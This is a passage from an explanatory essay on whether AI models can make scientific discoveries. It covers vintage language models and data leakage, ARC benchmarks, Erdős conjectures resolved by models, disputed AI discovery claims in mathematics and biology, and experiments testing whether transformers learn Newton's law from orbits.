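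The training cutoff does affect the probabilities these models assign to sentences about later events, but those probabilities are a poor test of foresight. A model with a 1930 cutoff will assign a low probability to a sentence about a television broadcast or a satellite partly because of its vocabulary. A more informative test would describe an event that happened and one that did not in equally familiar words, then compare the probabilities the model assigns to them.

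The programming test comes closer to the reach claim, since nobody in 1930 had written a program in Python or any other modern language. Levine and colleagues put several example programs in the prompt and then gave the model problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked. This is a generous rule. If each attempt independently has a 2 per cent chance of working, the chance of at least one success is

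$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

Even so, vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting one, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by copying it and changing a plus to a minus.

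Levine and colleagues suggest that this reflects an understanding of inverse functions. That may be right, but changing one sign is also among the first edits that a program making small random changes would make. The training text already contained the idea that subtraction undoes addition. Only the notation was new, and talkie had to learn it from a handful of examples. Doing so counts against the strictest version of the reach claim but falls far short of invention.

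To measure how much the old text limits talkie's performance, its makers trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin did better on average, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on knowledge questions. The two models performed similarly on basic language and numeracy.

The twins differ in more than the dates of their training text. All of talkie's text came from paper, and automatic transcription introduced many errors. In a controlled test, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human ones. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to about 70 per cent. The project's software group, talkie-lm, also warns in its documentation that the two collections differ significantly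 in subject matter. If talkie fails at something its twin can do, the cause could be the lack of more recent text, the transcription errors or the difference in subject matter.

Talkie is also weak even on its own period. *Chronologic* (2026), a September test of how well language models represent the past, gave the chat version of talkie 22.6 for historical knowledge, against 94.4 for Kimi K3 and 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the test measured how much probability each model assigned to authentic historical answers, the base version of talkie beat the models it was compared with. So talkie has learned how people wrote much better than what they knew. Like a person who knew little of the physics of 1930, it would not be expected to make the discoveries of the next decade.

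### Later text in the training data

Results from a vintage model depend on keeping later text out of its training data. Researchers call a failure to do so leakage, and it has proved difficult to prevent. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, one version of talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

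Much of this leakage comes from the way libraries record books. A novel from 1900 may have an introduction from 1960, and a catalogue may give the wrong date. Luo and colleagues' model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, yet it had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to journals that began before the cutoff and continued long after it, for which the catalogue gave only the year the series started. Transcription can also add leaks, because modern AI systems that read scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts into old text.

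Luo and colleagues then measured leakage by asking several vintage models about 1,744 historical events. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, graded the answers. A strict pass required the correct year and some correct information that was not in the question. A relaxed pass did not require the year.

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff, strict | Events after the cutoff, strict | Events after the cutoff, relaxed |
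|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, chat version | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, best on the strict measure | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The leakage rates are low, but the models also failed to recall most of the earlier events, which their training data should have covered. GPT-1900 missed about 94 per cent of those events on the strict measure, so its failure to recall later ones is weak evidence that they were absent from its training data. An average over many events is also a poor guide to whether leakage has affected a test of one discovery. A single physics textbook from 1925 in the collection could spoil a test of relativity while barely changing the rate.

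The chat training also brings in modern influence. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during reinforcement learning, then trained talkie further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier version wrote in the style of internet lists. In his blog post *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) therefore distinguishes the base model from the chat model, which was shaped partly by systems trained on the modern web. Luo and colleagues tried to limit modern influence by allowing only answers built from the words of the historical source and a short list of common function words, but a modern model still helped write and select the questions.

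### Quantum theory from Victorian physics

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, used a vintage model to attempt a real scientific discovery. His GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion tokens, less than a tenth as many as talkie. He trained it further on physics texts and taught it to follow instructions. He then used reinforcement learning on what his model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, calls physics contradictions, observations that 19th-century theory could not explain.

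One of these was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light were simply a wave, brighter light should give each electron more energy. In experiments, brighter light releases more electrons, but their maximum energy depends on the light's frequency. In 1905 Einstein explained this by proposing that light delivers energy in packets of size $hf$, where $f$ is the frequency and $h$ is a constant. If an electron needs energy $W$ to escape from the metal, its maximum energy afterwards is

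$$K_{\max} = hf - W$$

张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, describes the results. Hla's model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea. Mostly it failed, producing plausible phrases from old physics without connecting the observations. Even the good answer, as reported, lacks the link between a pulse's energy and its frequency, which is needed to test the theory.

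The model card gives a peak score of 0.58 on Hla's set of physics problems and lists a later version as the best. The score is hard to interpret because the card doesn't give the scale or the criteria for a correct explanation. A grader who knows how the physics turned out may also give too much credit to a vague sentence that happens to suggest the right answer.

Hla's method gave the model a lot of help. Physicists around 1900 had many unexplained results and didn't know which ones would overturn their theories. Hla gave the model the results that did, after training that rewarded it for reasoning about why the old physics failed. The model also received a version of Einstein's lift thought experiment, in which someone inside a closed lift can't tell whether they are feeling gravity or acceleration, one of the main ideas behind general relativity.

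It would help to test the model on N-rays as a control. The French physicist René Blondlot announced this supposed new kind of radiation in 1903, but other scientists soon found that they could not reproduce his results. If the model offered a revolutionary theory of N-rays as readily as one of light, its success with light would mean much less. The training data may also include later text. The card for a related model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, states that the standard 22-billion-token base model "includes some post-1900 data", and Hla built a separate version to exclude it.

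His other model, *GPT-1905*, could support a sharper test of the framing claim. Its training text ends just before Einstein published special relativity, and according to its card it knows of Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron. By 1904 Lorentz had written down most of the equations that special relativity uses, including one for a "local time" that depends on motion:

$$t' = \frac{t - vx/c^2}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

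Lorentz treated $t'$ as a mathematical aid, whereas Einstein took it to be the time that a moving clock shows. If the collection covers Lorentz's work well enough, it already contains the mathematics and lacks only Einstein's interpretation. An answer that only repeated the equation, even accurately, would fail this test.

### General relativity from a 1911 library

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He regards this as a test of general intelligence in machines. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a broader version in which a system would have to rediscover scientific breakthroughs independently.

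Tom Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, expects language models to fail. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's starting assumptions but could not come up with those assumptions. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains his reasoning. Models learn from the gap between prediction and observation, and in Einstein's day that gap was tiny. Newton's theory worked very well except for a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain by an unseen planet, Vulcan. A system that only reduced errors would also propose an unseen planet. Zahavy thinks Einstein got further by imagining what a falling person would feel, and that a machine would need a simulation of the physical world to do the same.

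He is right that the data alone did not point to general relativity, but a conflict between theories can also reveal a problem. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity does not allow any influence to travel faster than light. Both theories were in print by 1911, so a system that compared them could find the conflict without new measurements. Finding the conflict would not be enough to resolve it, though. In 1912 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that fitted special relativity but got Mercury's orbit wrong.

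The cutoff date also matters to Zahavy's argument that a language model can't reach the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Einstein published that idea in 1907 and developed it in a paper of 1911, so training data that ran to the end of 1911 would contain it. A model that used it to complete general relativity would have done something extraordinary, but it wouldn't have come up with the idea itself. A test of whether a model could do that would need a cutoff before 1907.

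General relativity does have one big advantage as a test, which is that nobody has to grade it by how much it sounds like Einstein. The theory predicts that the point where a planet comes closest to the Sun will move forward on each orbit by the angle

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a (1 - e^2)}$$

Here $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the Sun's mass, $c$ the speed of light, $a$ half the long axis of the orbit and $e$ a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.104 seconds of arc per orbit, or 43 per century, which matches the drift astronomers had already measured. If a theory produced this number without adjustment, it would be hard to attribute to lucky wording. Testers could also ask for a prediction about something not yet observed in 1911, such as how far the Sun bends passing starlight.

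If a model passed, and its makers could rule out leakage, the reach claim would be refuted for practical purposes. The result would also be strong evidence against the framing claim, because general relativity replaces the force of gravity with the curvature of space and time. But the model would have to choose its own best theory, and its makers would have to report how many attempts it took. If the model wrote a million candidate theories and a modern physicist picked out the right one, the physicist would have supplied the judgement that Felin thinks machines lack.

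A failure would be much weaker evidence than a success, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find general relativity. A vintage model trained on English text, like talkie, would also lack a large part of what Einstein read. He published his early papers in German, and much of the mathematics he needed had appeared in French and Italian. A model that only reads and writes also cannot obtain a missing measurement. This would matter less for general relativity, which Einstein reached largely by reasoning, than for quantum theory, where experiments kept forcing physicists to revise their ideas.

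The most serious obstacle is capability. The supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, which could not do original research in physics even though its training data included modern textbooks. In April 2026 they hoped to release an intermediate model at the level of GPT-3 from 2020 that summer, but *Chronologic* was still testing the 13-billion-parameter version in September. The models strong enough to attempt the test have all been trained on text about Einstein, and a model limited to the science of 1911 will probably be too weak unless researchers learn to get much more out of the same text.

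## New problems and claimed discoveries

Vintage language models are too weak to show much about discovery, and the strongest current models may have been trained on the answers to published problems. Researchers therefore test the strongest models on newly invented or unsolved problems.

The results of such tests can be new in four ways. A new instance is an unseen case of a familiar kind, like one more chest X-ray. A new consequence follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept, but nobody had derived it before. A new hypothesis about the world, such as that an unknown virus is causing a pneumonia, can be false even if the reasoning behind it is good, so it needs support from observations. A new concept or problem changes what people can ask, as Einstein's reinterpretation of Lorentz's "local time" did. Correct results of the first two kinds already count against the reach claim,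 but the framing claim is mostly about concepts and problems.

### Scrambled alphabets and coloured grids

When Felin and Sako argued in 2025 that AI looks backwards, part of their evidence was that models failed at two kinds of puzzle. One kind uses strings of letters. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, then *ijkl* should change to *ijkm*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. A model could have learned this from similar puzzles in its training text, so researchers also scramble the alphabet. Suppose it begins

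$$m\quad t\quad c\quad x\quad a\quad r\quad k$$

and *mtcx* changes to *mtca*. What should *tcxa* change to? The letter after *a* is now *r*, so the answer is *tcxr*. Anyone who slips back into the ordinary alphabet will write *tcxb*.

*Response* (2023) used scrambled alphabets, some with steps of two letters instead of one, as counterexamples to a claim that GPT-3 could reason by analogy. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested GPT models on alphabets with two to 20 letters out of place. The models did worse than on the ordinary alphabet, although they could usually name the next letter when the researchers asked for it directly.

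Webb, Holyoak and Lu, who had made the original claim, replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models' difficulty was counting along an unfamiliar list. GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could write and run code to count. This supports their explanation, because the code could find a letter's position but GPT-4 still had to work out what the puzzle required. It also shows that GPT-4 was unreliable without the tool. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so both findings are weak evidence about current models.

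The other kind of puzzle, called ARC, comes from the AI researcher François Chollet and uses grids of coloured cells. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Here is a small invented example, with numbers for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

$$\begin{bmatrix}0&3&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}0&3&0\\0&3&0\\0&3&0\end{bmatrix}\qquad\qquad\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\5&0&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\5&0&0\\5&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

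The pair on the left fits two rules. Perhaps the colour fills its whole column, or perhaps it only spreads down to the bottom edge. The pair on the right rules out filling the column, because the cell above the 5 stays empty. A new grid with two coloured cells should therefore change like this:

$$\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&7\\2&0&0\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&7\\2&0&7\end{bmatrix}$$

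According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the top score in the 2024 ARC competition was 55.5 per cent, under limits on computing power. Some programs solved the original puzzles by trying huge numbers of possible rules. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) kept the format but used puzzles chosen to resist this method, and the 2025 winner scored only 24 per cent on them. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified a score of 97.5 per cent on the original puzzles by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

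Each ARC puzzle has its own rule, so a model can't reach such a score by memorising old answers. Felin and Sako's evidence from these puzzles is therefore out of date. But the puzzles are new instances of a single format, and developers have had years to train models on similar ones.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the objective. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, the player has to find out what each action does by trying it, build a model that predicts what will happen next, and work out what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, but the best AI score at release was 0.50 per cent.

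The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number people need, because a program can finish levels without understanding much about them. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) demonstrated this with an untrained program on a preview version of the benchmark. The program kept a map of every position it had reached and every action it had tried there, and always took the shortest route to an untried action. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels, far more than agents built on the leading language models of the time.

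In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It passes each new state of the game to the model, sends back the model's chosen action, and controls what the model can keep from earlier turns. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between turns and condensed the record when it grew too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

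| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. This suggests that its main problem with the Standard harness was losing track of its earlier reasoning, not failing to work out the rules. OpenAI had reported a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

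The Standard harness is the right one for comparing models because it gives every model the same minimal help. The adapter shows how well Astra plays when it can use the memory features OpenAI designed for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely reported comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which the outlet had itself published. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparison exaggerated the progress from Sol to Astra.

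The higher score is fair evidence for the reach claim, though, because people also remember how they reasoned a few moves ago, and the memory features contain nothing about the rules of any game. The ability may not be unique to Astra. Claude Opus 5 has an official score of 30.16 per cent, and Strands Agents claims that it scores 99.95 per cent with the Strands harness, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

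Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure.

Astra's notes are relevant to the framing claim because Astra invented a shorthand for recording objects, rules and the positions of controls. In a separate test where it could run code, it started a maze game by writing a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. It also checked its predictions against what happened. Unlike the hospital program, Astra chose the objects and rules in its description of the game and extended that description as it played.

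However, designers had given every game fixed rules and a definite goal, so each game had a correct description to find. ARC Prize notes that the real world is more complex and open-ended, and does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. The games are new instances, though much more demanding than the coloured grids.

### Problems that nobody had solved

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the problems, didn't know about. The literature search was useful, but it produced no new mathematics.

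Bloom has since helped to build a stricter test with Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes how Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, looking for ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and an offline library of mathematics papers, but no internet access or human help. Fixing the list in advance prevents anyone from reporting only the successes.

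A pre-release version of Astra resolved two of the 68. Four other recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five. The computing for all the attempts cost more than $220,000.

One of the five was a question that Erdős had worked on since 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which different selections always have different totals. Here are two such sets:

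$$\{1, 2, 4, 8\} \qquad\qquad \{3, 5, 6, 7\}$$

Each has 16 possible selections, counting the empty one, and 16 different totals. But the largest number in the second set is only 7, so the numbers fit into a smaller range. Erdős conjectured that there is a limit to this. If a set has $n$ numbers and the largest is $N$, he thought that some fixed $c > 0$ satisfies

$$N \geq c \cdot 2^n$$

for every set of this kind. The ratio $N/2^n$ is 0.5 for the first set and about 0.44 for the second, and mathematicians had managed to get it down to about 0.22. Astra proved that it can be as small as anyone likes, so no such $c$ exists. The disproof cost $405, too much to count towards the official score.

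One of Astra's two official successes also contradicted expert opinion. Erdős and two colleagues had suspected that a certain kind of infinite network exists, and Astra proved that it doesn't. If language models could only treat the most common view in their training text as true, as Felin and Holweg suggest, Astra's results should have agreed with Erdős both times. Astra could establish that he was wrong because the proof checker accepts a valid argument however unpopular its conclusion.

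These proofs are new consequences of accepted axioms. It is harder to say how original the ideas in them are. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method, and that experts need time to recognise this. Astra disproved the network conjecture in all six of its attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom counted three distinct arguments among them on a first look.

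Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the project's results page, reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. No model Epoch had tested could have learned the solutions in training, because the latest published training cutoff was in June. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model and covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model received about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published the results it judged significant. These results include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard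 problems.

Corrections began the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* cites a count by Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn papers. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also corrected proofs, statements and citations in 14 others.

About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November. For these, the main remaining check is whether the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Experts need to read the others, some of which are very hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague couldn't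 follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones.

The release therefore contains many new consequences of known axioms, along with a larger number of claims that nobody has fully checked. It can't show how often the model succeeds. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands. The solutions to Bloom's problems are more informative about the success rate, because he chose the list before the release and OpenAI had no say in it.

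### Enzymes, repeats and vaults

A mathematician can check a proof without knowing where it came from, but a claim about biology needs an experiment. People also disagree about where Anthropic's enzyme discovery came from.

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a new enzyme system in jumbo phages, viruses that infect bacteria. Its scientists had given Claude five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked it to look for interesting new ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, the microbial system that scientists use to edit genes, but Anthropic has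 not shown what the new system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen replied that his group had studied the same enzymes for four years. In his account, reported in the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he first came across them in 2022, and his group also identified the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He said the group had regularly used Anthropic's models for the previous three years for tasks such as writing code. In doing so, it had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes, as well as an unpublished analysis of an experiment whose data Anthropic's agents later retrieved. The *New York Times*, which originally published the article, reviewed messages and figures that seem to support his account of how much the group used Claude.

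Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no published description of the system. Mestre accepts that he can't be sure his work played any part. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic acknowledged earlier research on the enzyme and claimed only to have recognised the pattern beside it.

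If Mestre is right, specialists knew about the system before Claude found it, but Claude may still have gone beyond its data. If nothing from Copenhagen reached the model, it found the pattern independently, and a rediscovery counts against the reach claim as much as a first discovery would. If the drafts did reach it, the search may have relied partly on recall. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing the agents' full records and by repeating the search with a version of Claude whose training ended before Mestre's group shared its work.

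At best, the evidence supports a new example of an enzyme gene beside an array of repeats. Anthropic has also proposed that the enzyme depends on RNA made from the repeats. Infected microbes produce a lot of this RNA, as one would expect if this were true, but nobody has reported an experiment that removes the RNA to see whether the enzyme still works.

A result from November has more experimental support. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) describes work on vaults, hollow barrel-shaped protein particles whose function is unknown. With Claude's help, Anthropic's researchers searched a database of 15 billion proteins and found relatives of the main vault protein in bacteria and phages. They put candidate genes into *E. coli*, and fifteen of the genes produced protein that the researchers could purify. They report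 that seven of these proteins assembled into vault-like particles.

The hypothesis that such proteins form vaults could be tested, and it apparently failed for eight of the 15. Claude's share of the credit is uncertain. The biochemist Edward Marcotte noted that earlier studies had pointed to vault proteins in bacteria and phages, and thought the laboratory confirmation was the real advance. Independent experts have not yet reviewed the work.

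### Who poses the problem

Sako objected that somebody has to choose which problem to solve, and in nearly all of these cases people did. Erdős and other mathematicians posed the 68 conjectures, game designers set the goals in ARC-AGI-3, and Anthropic's scientists decided to look for reverse transcriptases. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark measures the ability "to solve problems, not to find them". They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results in a proof) harder than proving them.

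Litt's remark also counts in Astra's favour. Nobody gave Astra any lemmas for the 1931 conjecture, so it must have found useful intermediate steps itself. Erdős had set the goal, but choosing steps towards it is a small-scale version of the ability that Sako attributes only to people.

Finding this proof is still far from forming a new concept. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices, which are regular arrangements of points, and found this a more natural way to see the problem. Lattices are an old idea, but he used them to frame the problem in a new way. Astra might have been able to do this too, but its task was only to produce a proof that the checker would accept, and the checker doesn't reward a clearer way of thinking.

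The 722 manuscripts may contain a better example. According to Infobae, several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were highly specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this and has not published the prompts. If the mathematicians are right, the model can produce new problems as well as solve them. But a program can generate any number of questions that nobody needs answered, so the value of these depends on whether mathematicians find them worth pursuing. That will take much longer to find out than whether the proofs are valid.

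## Whether models form concepts, and whether the concepts are ours

Bloom understood Astra's proof better once he thought about it in terms of lattices. A model might form useful concepts too, without writing them down. To find out, researchers either look for a concept inside the network or give the network a new task that the concept would make easy. The results of the two approaches seem to contradict each other. Any concepts models do have may differ from the ones people use, which becomes a problem when people give a machine a goal in their own terms.

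### What a concept does for a learner

A farmer wants to know how much each of two fertilizers will help his crops, but he can run only one trial. If he knows nothing about how fertilizers work, he can't learn about one by trying the other. If he knows that both work mainly by supplying nitrogen, he can try them together and use the result to estimate both effects. Davies and Sankar (2026) use this example in *The value of conceptual knowledge* to work out how useful a concept is. The farmer can't see nitrogen, but with the concept he can infer how the two unknown effects are related.

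Let $\rho$ be the correlation that the farmer expects between the two effects before the trial. Suppose he is as uncertain about each effect as the harvest is variable for other reasons. In Davies and Sankar's model, the best trial of a fixed size then removes this share of his uncertainty (measured as variance):

$$\frac{(1+\rho)^2}{2(2+\rho)}$$

A farmer who sees no connection between the fertilizers has $\rho = 0$, and his trial removes 25 per cent. One who knows about nitrogen might have $\rho = 0.9$, and his trial removes 62 per cent.

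Concepts help most when data are scarce but not absent. With no trials, the farmer has nothing to apply the idea of nitrogen to. The idea becomes more useful over the first few trials, but its value disappears as the number of trials grows without limit, because he would eventually learn both effects without it. In a related experiment in Uganda, farmers who received concepts along with data made more profitable decisions than those who received only data.

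Davies and Sankar think people currently have an edge over AI here. Newton used gravity to connect falling apples with the orbits of planets, whereas AI, they say, relies on finding patterns in large sets of data. The works they cite for this description date from 2009 and 2016, so they are weak evidence about language models. Their definition of a concept also doesn't require a human mind. In their model, the concept of nitrogen leads the farmer to expect two effects to be similar, and a program can have that expectation too. This suggests testing a network by teaching it about a few cases and checking whether its predictions about related cases change in the way the concept implies.

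### Orbits without gravity

A network can predict very well and still fail such a test. Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ of two bodies and the distance $r$ between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Newton's law of gravitation explains both the tides and the path of a cannonball. A network that had learned something like this law would have a world model, a representation of how part of the world works that the network can use for tasks beyond the one it was trained on.

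Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer could go from predicting planets' orbits, as Kepler did, to learning the laws that explain them, as Newton did. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each, turned each one into a sequence of positions, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. It predicted extremely well, even for solar systems it had not seen. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

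Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further on a different task, predicting the force on a planet. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points. A network that already represented gravity should have needed little more data, but this one predicted the force at the other points poorly.

To find out what law the network's predictions followed, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, including these two:

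$$F \propto \cos\big(\cos(2.19\,m_1)\big) \qquad\qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

Neither resembles gravity, and the first doesn't depend on distance. As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted the force in a new case from the two most similar cases it had seen, and the search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples. The examples were therefore good enough to learn from, given the right description of each system.

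Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law of force for each sample. It may be more accurate to say that it had no law of force, because a search for formulas always returns a formula, and if the predictions were bad, we would expect the formulas to be unrelated.

In a small test, three language models from the first half of 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) each received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor, although Newton's law of gravitation had surely appeared many times in their training data. The prompt described the orbit but did not mention that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise that the law was relevant, which is a different ability from knowing it.

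### Why the network found ellipses

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own random code, so before training the codes for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for positions at opposite ends of the solar system. Training produced only a rough map, in which a simple reading of the codes accounted for about 86 per cent of the variation in the true coordinates. A network that can't work out distances accurately is unlikely to work out a force that depends on them.

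Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on positions written as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up quickly and could send a predicted planet into the sun, so they added random noise to the training inputs to teach the networks to recover. These changes improved the predictions but didn't produce Newton's law. When a network received the last 100 positions, its activations (the signals inside it) encoded the shape of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998 and the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. When it received only the last two positions, the pattern reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

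Two positions are enough because of how Newton's laws work. If $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\vec a_t$ its acceleration towards the sun and $\Delta t$ a short time between steps, then

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends that path towards the sun. A network given only two positions can't fit a curve to a long stretch of orbit, so the easiest way to predict the bend is to compute the sun's pull.

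This changes how to interpret the first experiment, because an ellipse is also a concept, and nobody had programmed ellipses into the networks. The networks that used them also predicted better over long stretches, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. If training rewards only predicting orbits, Kepler's concept is the better one to have. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would do better on cases unlike its training data. A comet that passes the sun once and never returns would be a good test, because its path is not an ellipse.

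However, Liu and colleagues gave the network an important hint. They showed it two positions because they knew that Newton's laws need only two, which a scientist looking for an unknown law would not have known. Their task was also easier than the original one because every simulated sun had the same strength of gravity, so a planet's acceleration depended only on its position.

### Street maps and game boards

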